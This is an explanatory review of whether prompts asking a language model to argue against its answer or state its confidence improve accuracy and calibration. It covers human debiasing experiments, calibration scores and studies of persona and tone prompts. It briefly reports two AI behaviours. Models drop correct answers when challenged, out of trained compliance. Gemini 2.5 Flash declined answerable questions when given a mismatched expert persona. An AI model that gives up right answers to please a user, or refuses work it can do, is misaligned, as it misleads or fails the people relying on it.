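# Do Devil's Advocacy and Uncertainty Prompts Make Language Models More Accurate and Better Calibrated?

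## What the instructions are and where the idea came from

A devil's advocacy prompt instructs a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to argue against an answer, usually its own. An uncertainty prompt instructs the model to state how sure it is. Users and developers add these prompts to their questions because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and because the prompts are easy to add. Some users and developers want more right answers and others want a warning when an answer is unreliable, but a prompt can achieve one of these goals without the other.

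### How a model answers, and what can go right or wrong

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a prompt (all the text that the user and the developer have supplied) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model's input therefore includes what it has already written, so an objection early in a reply can change the answer that comes after it.

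Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection. At this stage, the model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on human ratings, which makes the kind of reply people prefer more probable. This is why a model follows an instruction like "argue against your answer". Developers also train some models, called reasoning models, to write out long reasoning before they answer, and these models may raise objections without any prompt.

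Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's final answer is correct. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. If it gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 mistakes. If it gives each right answer 95% confidence and each wrong one 85%, it is badly overconfident, but anyone who knows to set a cutoff between those two values can find every mistake.

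There are two ways to measure a model's confidence. Stated confidence is what the model writes in its reply, as a number or in words. Token confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, which a developer with the right access can see. The two can differ, as when a model gives the decisive word a probability of 60% but writes that it is 95% sure.

### One question, three instructions

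One example question is "Which city lies farther north, Rome or New York?" The answer is Rome, by a little over one degree of latitude, though New York's colder winters tempt many people to answer New York. The plain question is the control prompt, the baseline for comparing the other versions.

The first family of instructions tells the model to argue against its own answer: "Give the strongest reason why your answer may be wrong, then give your final answer." A model that first answered New York may then write down the two latitudes and correct itself. But for a model that first answered Rome, the obvious objection is that New York has colder winters. If the model switches because of that objection, the prompt has turned a right answer into a wrong one. A change of answer in either direction is called a flip, and accuracy rises only when flips from wrong to right outnumber flips from right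 to wrong.

Instructions in the second family ask the model to state its confidence, as in "Answer, then give the probability from 0 to 100 that your answer is correct." Other versions ask for words such as "fairly sure", or let the model decline to answer. The model need not look for new reasons, and its answer may well stay the same. The user gets a confidence estimate, whose usefulness depends on its calibration and discrimination.

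The instruction "Answer in the voice of a veteran geography teacher" belongs to the third family, style-only changes. It requires no new reasoning or statement of confidence, but it can still change answers because any added text changes the input from which the model computes its probabilities. This makes it a useful comparison. If a devil's advocacy prompt and the geography teacher prompt each raise accuracy by two points, the arguing probably didn't cause the gain.

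### Reasons against one's own answer

Psychologists tried the first family of instructions on people long before anyone tried it on language models. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) started from earlier studies showing that people were too sure of their answers to quiz questions. In those studies, answers given 90% confidence were right only about 75% of the time, and answers that people called certain were wrong about one time in five. The three psychologists suspected that people who have settled on an answer attend to the evidence for it and neglect the rest.

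Their first experiment used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Each of 68 volunteers answered ten questions without listing reasons and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they first listed every reason they could find for and against both answers and rated the strength of each reason. In the second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each.

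| What people wrote | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7%* | .022 → .005* |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | .020 → .018 |
| One contradicting reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | .015 → .009* |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | .012 → .006 |

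*In each cell the plain condition comes first. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.*

The full list of reasons cut overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) from 9.1 points to 2.8. Nearly two thirds of that drop came from a rise in accuracy that may be luck, since none of the four accuracy changes was statistically significant. In the second experiment, the contradicting reason improved calibration, while the supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Calibration error fell by the same .006 in the mixed condition, which Koriat and colleagues treated as a failure, so the contrast between the last two rows is weaker than it looks.

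Koriat and colleagues also checked which of the written reasons in their first experiment went with high confidence. The strength of the first reason for the chosen answer correlated .66 with confidence, while the strength of the first reason against it had almost no correlation. They concluded that having to write counter-reasons lowers confidence in general, but people still use the supporting evidence to decide which answers deserve more confidence. So a person can become better calibrated without getting much better at spotting which answers are wrong (discrimination).

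In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984, *Considering the opposite*) found that getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment studied how people weigh new evidence about social issues, and the other studied how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Both measured bias rather than correct answers, but the comparison is relevant to prompting because "be careful and objective" is one of the easiest lines to add to a prompt.

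The reason the method works is less settled. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to reduce biased judgment, lists several possible explanations. People may choose a point midway between two possibilities, feel less certain and move toward the middle, or judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. The first two would make an overconfident person more moderate even if the objection were worthless.

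### A second guess from the same head

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) used a similar instruction to improve numerical estimates by averaging two guesses from the same person. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, their average misses by 15, which is no better than picking one at random would do on average. If the guesses are 110 and 80, their average misses by only 5, even though 80 is a worse guess than 110. A second guess helps when its error differs from that of the first, ideally because the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth.

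They had 101 students in Basel guess the dates of 40 historical events. About half then simply guessed again. The others followed instructions to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, work out whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with the instructions and by 0.3 points without them. Averaging one student's guess with another's improved it by 7.1 points. The second guesses made with the instructions were not reliably better than the first ones alone, so the gain came from the averaging. About a quarter of the students who followed the instructions ended up less accurate.

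Even this result depends on the scoring. White and Antonakis (2013) reanalyzed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students without the script had repeated their first guess exactly on 20% of the questions, compared with under 1% for students with it. The original score was each student's median improvement across questions, which was zero for more than half of the unscripted group because so many of their guesses were unchanged. When they instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups improved by 5.1 years.

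In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage of the script depends on the accuracy measure. They defended their own measure by arguing that people are reluctant to change a guess and that the script was meant to overcome this reluctance. The case for averaging two guesses still holds after this dispute, but the case for adding the devil's advocate script is much weaker. Prompts for language models often omit the averaging anyway and ask for a final answer that replaces the first.

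### Dissent on assignment

In these experiments people criticised their own answers, whereas a devil's advocate traditionally criticises someone else's. From 1587 to 1983, for example, the Catholic Church had an official who argued against each candidate for sainthood. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigning someone to dissent works, and described two tests of the practice in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

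In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both kinds of dissenter. Afterwards, people who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their existing view.

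*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment, in which people proposed solutions to a management problem and the researchers counted and graded them. Sincere dissent beat three versions of the devil's advocate. In one version, everyone knew that the advocate really believed the position, so the only remaining difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue it. Nemeth's explanation is that listeners see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. Neither experiment measured whether people reached correct answers, and both involved an audience, so they are a closer match for debates between models than for a model criticising itself.

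### Would it work on a language model?

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) gives the clearest argument that these prompts can help. A model's training text contains counterarguments, failed replications and descriptions of common biases, but a plain question tends to bring out the popular version of a topic. Hills argues that a model can evaluate a claim only once it has been written out, so the user should ask for the missing material. Hills considers the question "could you be wrong?" general enough to stay useful as models change.

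Hills tried it on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, with three examples:

- Told to assign either "Sara" or "John" to each of a list of words, the model gave home and family to Sara and salary and career to John. After the follow-up question it pointed out the gender stereotype.
- It picked an answer to a medical question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had made up. After the follow-up it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.
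- Its account of the "too much choice" effect, the idea that more options leave people less able to choose or less satisfied, left out the evidence against it. That evidence includes a meta-analysis of 50 experiments with an average effect of "virtually zero". The follow-up brought out the controversy.

Hills ran each example more than ten times with consistent results, and found comparable examples with models from three other companies. These are demonstrations, without accuracy or calibration scores. All three examples also begin with a deficient reply, so they cannot show how often the same question would lead a model to abandon a good answer. The medical example came from a benchmark on which, according to Hills, the best model recognised the limits of its knowledge only 3.7% of the time. Rerunning that benchmark with the follow-up question, ideally with some real diseases mixed in,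 would have produced a score.

One reason to expect less from models than from people is that a model has no independent second view. Averaging two guesses helped the Basel students to the extent that the errors in those guesses differed, and another person's guess helped more than their own second one. A model that criticises its own answer relies on the same training that produced the answer, and it has that answer in its input. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, both the objection and the revised answer may contain it.

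The other is compliance. Post-training rewards models for doing what users ask, and a user who asks for an objection will nearly always get one. In all three exchanges that Hills prints, the model begins its second reply with "Yes". The human studies may mislead here. Koriat and colleagues found that people had trouble writing a reason against their own answer, and they had to exclude 11 of 66 participants who wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead. For a person, that difficulty may be a sign that the answer is sound, but a language model can write a fluent case against almost any answer, including right ones, which models sometimes abandon when challenged.

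## Scoring accuracy and calibration

Measured accuracy depends on which answers count as correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, marked short answers from five models under two rules. Exact matching gave an average accuracy of 38.7%. A lenient rule, which also accepted answers that contained the reference answer or formed part of it, gave 49.3%. So a prompt that makes a model wordier can lower its measured accuracy under exact matching without making any answer worse.

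Researchers score confidence using two numbers per question: the confidence p, between 0 and 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They commonly combine these into four scores, and a prompt can improve one score while another stays the same or gets worse.

### Four scores for confidence

The simplest score is overconfidence, with C for average confidence and A for accuracy:

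overconfidence = C − A

A positive value means the model is overconfident, and a negative value means it is underconfident. This score can hide errors because opposite ones cancel. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on half of its questions and 30% on the other half, and gets 60% right in both halves. Its overconfidence score is zero, although its confidence differs from its accuracy by 30 points in each half.

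Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. The tester sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy inside each one. If bin k holds nₖ answers with average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

The model with the cancelling errors has an ECE of 0.30, but ECE doesn't show whether the errors come from too much confidence or too little. ECE can also be gamed. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer pushes ECE towards zero.

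Small tests can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of ten answers, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, purely by chance. With a thousand answers, the average difference is about 1 point. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that this noise makes ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias is worst for well-calibrated models and small samples. A prompt that calibrates a model very well may therefore still appear to leave an error of several points.

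The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower is better, and a model can expect its best score by giving the true probability each time. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a split of the score that Murphy derived in 1973:

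Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − A)² + A(1 − A)

The term (cₖ − aₖ)² measures calibration error, much as ECE does but with squared gaps. The term (aₖ − A)² measures discrimination, which lowers the Brier score as the bins' accuracies move away from the overall accuracy. The term A(1 − A) is the base uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy and equals the Brier score of a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Without the split, readers can't tell which of these terms a prompt has changed.

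AUROC measures discrimination on its own:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so subtracting ten points from all of them doesn't change AUROC. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, nor does it measure how often the model is right.

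### The same 60 right answers, scored three ways

Take a model that is right on 60 of 100 questions, and change only the confidence it states.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0 − 0 + 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 | 0.81 |

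When the model's stated confidence is always 90%, all answers fall into one bin, with a gap of 30 percentage points between confidence and the 60% accuracy. The 60 right answers add 0.01 each to the Brier sum and the 40 wrong ones add 0.81 each, for a total of 33, or 0.33 per question. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5.

If the model always states 60% confidence, its confidence matches its 60% accuracy. Right answers then score 0.16 each and wrong ones 0.36, for an average Brier score of 0.24. A developer could lower both ECE and the Brier score this way by adding "always state 60% confidence" to the prompt, but users would learn nothing more about any particular answer.

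With two levels of confidence, calibration is still perfect, because 45 of the 50 answers marked 90% are right, as are 15 of the 50 marked 30%. AUROC is computed by pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them. Another 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 are ties and count half, so the AUROC is 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81. This is the only row in which a user can use the confidence to decide which answers to trust. Discarding every answer marked 30% lowers the error rate among the remaining answers from 40% to 10%, but it also discards 15 right answers.

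*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example with a well-calibrated signal in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers.

Suppose the model with two levels of confidence gives 95% instead of 90%, and 85% instead of 30%. Its AUROC stays at 0.81, but its ECE rises to 0.30, the same as for the model that always gives 90%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. They are right about a system that acts on any answer above 80%. But a developer with some marked questions can learn that this model's 85% answers are right about 30% of the time, and correct for it. Poor discrimination is harder to repair, because no such correction can help when the model gives every answer the same confidence.

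Poor calibration can cancel out the benefit of good discrimination. Siegert describes a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right except in one sixth of cases, where it gives a probability of 100% and the event happens 55% of the time. Its Brier score is about 0.215. Always forecasting the average, 30%, would score slightly better, at 0.210.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a real example of the pattern in the table's last two rows. They asked small Qwen2.5 models to choose one of five labels, from certain to no idea, and converted the labels to calibrated probabilities. They also sampled ten answers per question and measured how much these agreed. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, the labels had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but the agreement measure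 had twice the discrimination (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Someone comparing the two on ECE alone would therefore have chosen the labels, the less useful signal. The probabilities from the labels mostly stayed close to the overall accuracy, and in nine of ten combinations of model and question set they never went above 50%.

### When the prompt also changes the answers

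The 100-question example holds accuracy fixed, but an instruction to argue against an answer often changes the answer. ECE and the Brier score then move even if confidence stays exactly where it was. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work this out for a model that gives every answer the same confidence q:

ECE = |A − q| and Brier score = q² + A(1 − 2q)

If a model always reports 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts its ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 and its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17, even though it is no better at judging its answers. Yang and colleagues compared different models, and across 40 comparisons, larger accuracy gaps went with larger ECE gaps in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.67). The same arithmetic applies when comparing two prompts given to one model.

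Confidence scores can also make a helpful prompt look harmful. In the earlier example, the model gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and 30% on the other 50. If a prompt corrects 20 of the 35 wrong answers in the 30% group without changing the stated confidence, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and no right answer is lost. The five mistakes made at 90% confidence, which are the hardest to spot, remain. Yet ECE worsens from 0 to 0.20, the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.23, and AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66.

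Yang and colleagues' strictest remedy is to compare calibration only on questions that both models get right or both get wrong. This kept a median of 78% of the questions in their tests, and the model that had looked better calibrated was often worse on those questions. Applied to prompts, the same method would separate changes in confidence from changes in accuracy. But it would exclude the questions where a prompt changes whether the answer is right, and those changes are the main point of a devil's advocacy prompt, so accuracy has to be reported alongside the calibration result.

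### Hard tests and easy tests

Developers seldom publish calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered outside study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In most sets, the models had to reason briefly, answer, and state a probability that the answer was right. Overall, their stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

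The nine-point average hides large differences in both directions. Here are three of the models on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and on reading questions from the SAT college entrance exam:

| Model | Logic puzzles: accuracy / confidence | Reading: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% / 86% | 93% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% / 71% | 99% / 83% |
| o3 | 97% / 82% | 98% / 76% |

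GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it got nearly two-thirds wrong, than on the reading questions, where it was almost always right. The puzzle figures cover only 86 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a usable form, but gaps of 50 points are far too large to be due to chance. Difficulty depends on the model. The same puzzles were easy for o3, a reasoning model, and it was underconfident on them.

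Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. If harder questions lower accuracy by 50 points and confidence by only 10, overconfidence grows by 40 points. The same weak response produces underconfidence when the questions get easier.

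Ordinary question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which little besides difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from American life tables. For each age in the range, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, and they add up the results. They can then compare each stated probability with the true one, without noise from individual deaths.

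With a margin of one year, the models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Claude Haiku 3's stated probabilities hardly changed with difficulty, so each 10-point rise in difficulty added about 10 points to its overconfidence, compared with about half a point for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between stated and true probabilities averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six models.

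The reasoning models may have done well partly because they had memorized the life tables, which are public. In 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies, an automated judge found strong signs that the model had used specific table values. But it found almost no such signs for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Michael and colleagues also class as a reasoning model and whose ECE was only 0.04. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only replies with no sign of the tables. All 11 models are now old, so these gaps may differ in size for current ones.

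Because of the hard-easy effect, the same prompt can improve calibration on one set of questions and worsen it on another, so testing on only one set can be misleading. If an instruction to be humble took ten points off every confidence GPT-4o states and changed nothing else, the gap between average confidence and accuracy would shrink from about 50 points to 40 on the logic puzzles. On the reading questions, where GPT-4o is already underconfident, the gap would grow from about 14 points to 24. AUROC would stay the same on both.

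The old human experiments have the same limitation. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers were already overconfident, so almost anything that made them less sure would have helped. Michael and colleagues cite the human research on considering why one might be wrong and suggest that similar prompts could reduce overconfidence in models, but they didn't test one. On their reading questions, 10 of the 11 models were underconfident, so lowering the models' confidence further would help only if it also raised accuracy or mainly affected wrong answers.

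### How the method of measurement moves the result

Even with the questions and answers fixed, some of the tester's choices can matter as much as the effect under study. Kim and Kang showed this for comparisons between stated and token confidence. They ran five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. Each model gave a short answer and a probability under one prompt. They then kept the answer, its mark and the stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token confidence (the geometric mean of its token probabilities).

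| Average over 20 combinations | Stated confidence | Token confidence after the bare question | Token confidence after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence discriminated better than token confidence after the bare question, and worse after the original prompt. The two ECE values for token confidence look identical but come from opposite errors. Token confidence averaged 15% after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 73% after the original prompt, which was too high in all 20 combinations.

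Within single combinations, changing the text shifted the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.287, compared with an average gap of 0.304 after the bare question. The AUROC gap shifted by 0.189, compared with an average gap of 0.145. In eight of the 20 combinations, changing the text clearly reversed which kind of confidence had the better ECE. Changing the formula used to estimate ECE had a much smaller effect, at most 0.027.

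Kim and Kang also added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. Most of the change in AUROC came when they added an instruction to give only a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. The request for a probability then barely changed how token confidence ranked the answers. A researcher who compares token confidence under two prompts may therefore be measuring the effect of a trivial difference in wording. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the study covers only open models giving short answers without reasoning first.

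The researchers also measured stated confidence by supplying an answer and asking only for the probability that it was correct. On one set of trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised confidence by 11 points. Across the question sets, a correct answer got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same number.

Ties like these are common because models use few different confidence values. On LifeEval, 91% of the values from models without long reasoning were multiples of five. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review texts as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used eight different values and gave 95% in more than half of its replies. With so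 few values, a user has few places to put a cutoff. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the labels left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next available cutoff, which set aside 39.7%.

Coarse confidence values can also make a comparison unfair. A common score is the area under a curve that shows how accuracy rises as the user rejects more of the low-confidence answers. Coarse values give this curve only a few real cutoffs, which some researchers connect with straight lines and others with steps. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of measuring confidence on four classification tasks. One method, which asks the model four times and takes the share of replies that agree, ranked first with straight lines (an area of 0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

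They recommend drawing the curve in steps rather than with straight lines between real cutoffs. If many answers share the highest confidence, rejecting some of them at random won't make the rest more accurate. But by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy once the user has rejected everything, so a straight line to that point shows a gain that no user could achieve. Straight lines are easier to defend elsewhere on the curve, because a user can always reject some of the tied answers at random.

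Their own remedy for the ties is to use the probabilities the model assigned to the possible digits of its confidence, instead of only the digits it wrote. This raised the number of distinct confidence values on the film reviews from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the labels. Averaged over the four tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed, so users mainly gained more choice of cutoff.

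## Changing only the style, and the controls a fair test needs

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to give a model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer." Such a role changes only the style, as does asking for the voice of a veteran geography teacher, so a devil's advocacy prompt has to improve accuracy more than a role does.

### Expert personas

*Playing Pretend*, a Wharton business school study by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), tested six OpenAI and Google models on 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. It compared a plain prompt with eleven personas. Eight were world-class experts in some field, and the other three were a layperson, a young child, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Every model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

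On the science questions, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt on any model. The only significant gain, 9.8 points, came from the young child persona on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Basil and colleagues treat it as a quirk of that model. On the other 300 questions, expert personas gave no significant gain on five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed significantly lower accuracy than the plain prompt. On the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, five expert personas helped, the engineering expert by 8.9 points. Matching the expert to the subject generally made no difference, and a physics expert, for example, did no better on physics questions.

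Personas with little knowledge did more harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models. The toddler prompt also tells the model to play someone who gets things wrong, so this result is weak evidence about tone. When told to play an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in more than 10 of 25 tries per question on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A refusal counts against accuracy even when the model could have answered correctly.

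The claim that personas help with writing but damage factual accuracy comes from Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They worked mostly with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, a very short expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks, which another model graded from 1 to 10, long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing, and lowered them in coding, mathematics and humanities.

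The evidence supports the accuracy half of the claim better than the writing half. Hu and colleagues also report separate results for five models, using a persona matched to each category. MMLU accuracy fell on all five. The writing score fell on four and rose on the fifth only from 7.20 to 7.30.

Some of the accuracy loss may also come from scoring problems rather than lost knowledge. On the social science questions, the persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A score below chance usually means that the model gave answers in a format the scoring couldn't parse, or that something else went wrong in the scoring.

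### Politeness, threats and feelings

The popular advice to be rude to chatbots rests largely on a test of 50 questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote each question in five tones and found that GPT-4o got 80.8% right with the very polite version and 84.8% with the very rude one. That four-point gap equals two questions out of 50. They repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer study with the same title (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), and the scores were 82.2% for very polite and 82.6% for very rude.

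The longer study also used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, with seven tones from flattery to death threats and ten runs of each. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) then retested the same four models on ten questions per subject. This time they told the models to reason step by step and made all the added sentences about equally long.

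| Model | No instruction to reason: neutral accuracy / gap between best and worst tone | Step-by-step reasoning: neutral accuracy / gap between best and worst tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 2.1 points | 87.8% / 1.2 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% / 11.1 points | 86.4% / 0.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% / 1.3 points | 90.1% / 2.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% / 12.5 points | 88.2% / 3.0 points |

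Without an instruction to reason, tone greatly affected the accuracy of two models, but no tone was best for every model. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest accuracy and GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano their lowest. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 10.4 points. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between modes of reasoning, but they describe this as speculation.

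The big gaps nearly disappeared in the later test. In the earlier test, the neutral prompt had nothing before the question, while the flattery was several sentences long, so the prompts differed in length as well as tone. The later test also used new wordings and switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects, each in very polite, neutral and very rude versions. Four of their 54 comparisons were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law, and the largest difference was 3.2 points. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of 54 comparisons would be significant by chance. There may still be a small real effect, since the very rude version did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons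 that included it, but these comparisons aren't independent because each rude result appears in two of them.

Emotional language has about as little effect. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and replacing "very" with "extremely" made little difference on medical questions. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, where someone's feelings could plausibly affect the answer, but no emotion helped consistently. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), emotional additions changed accuracy by between −0.1% (anger) and +2.2% (encouragement).

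These averages hide large effects on single questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each of the 198 science questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question." The two versions differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set. Someone who tries a new prompt on one hard question can therefore see a large, real improvement that doesn't predict how the prompt will do on the next question.

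This variation might be exploitable. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, and its choices matched or beat the average result of using one emotion throughout. Training the network requires questions with known answers, which somebody typing into a chatbot doesn't have.

### When asking for a short answer is not harmless

Telling a model to "be brief" can change its reasoning as well as its style. A model that doesn't reason before its reply has to reason in the reply, so an instruction to give only the answer removes the intermediate steps it would have used to reach that answer.

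The two tone tests suggest how much accuracy models can lose when told to answer without explaining. For the 50-question set, Dobariya and Kumar told the models to reply with only a letter, without explaining, and they seem to have kept that instruction for the 570 questions. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the neutral prompt was 6.5 points higher for GPT-4o and about 17 points higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but less than one point higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it replies without showing the reasoning, so the letter-only instruction may have shortened its visible answer without removing the reasoning. These figures are rough because the tests also differ in other ways, but they are several times larger than most of the tone effects.

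Slightly shorter reasoning had no consistent effect on accuracy. In the step-by-step test, the rude prompt included the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its shortest replies to this prompt, averaging 725 tokens against 800 for the neutral prompt, and had its lowest accuracy, 87.7% against 90.1%. But its accuracy was just as low with the very rude prompt, where its replies were as long as the neutral ones, so length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o also gave its shortest replies to the rude prompt, but that was where it was most accurate.

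Confidence prompts often include brevity instructions too, such as asking for "only the answer and a number." If a researcher compares such a prompt with a plain question that lets the model reason, accuracy may drop because the model reasons less, rather than because it was asked for its confidence. Both prompts should allow the same amount of reasoning.

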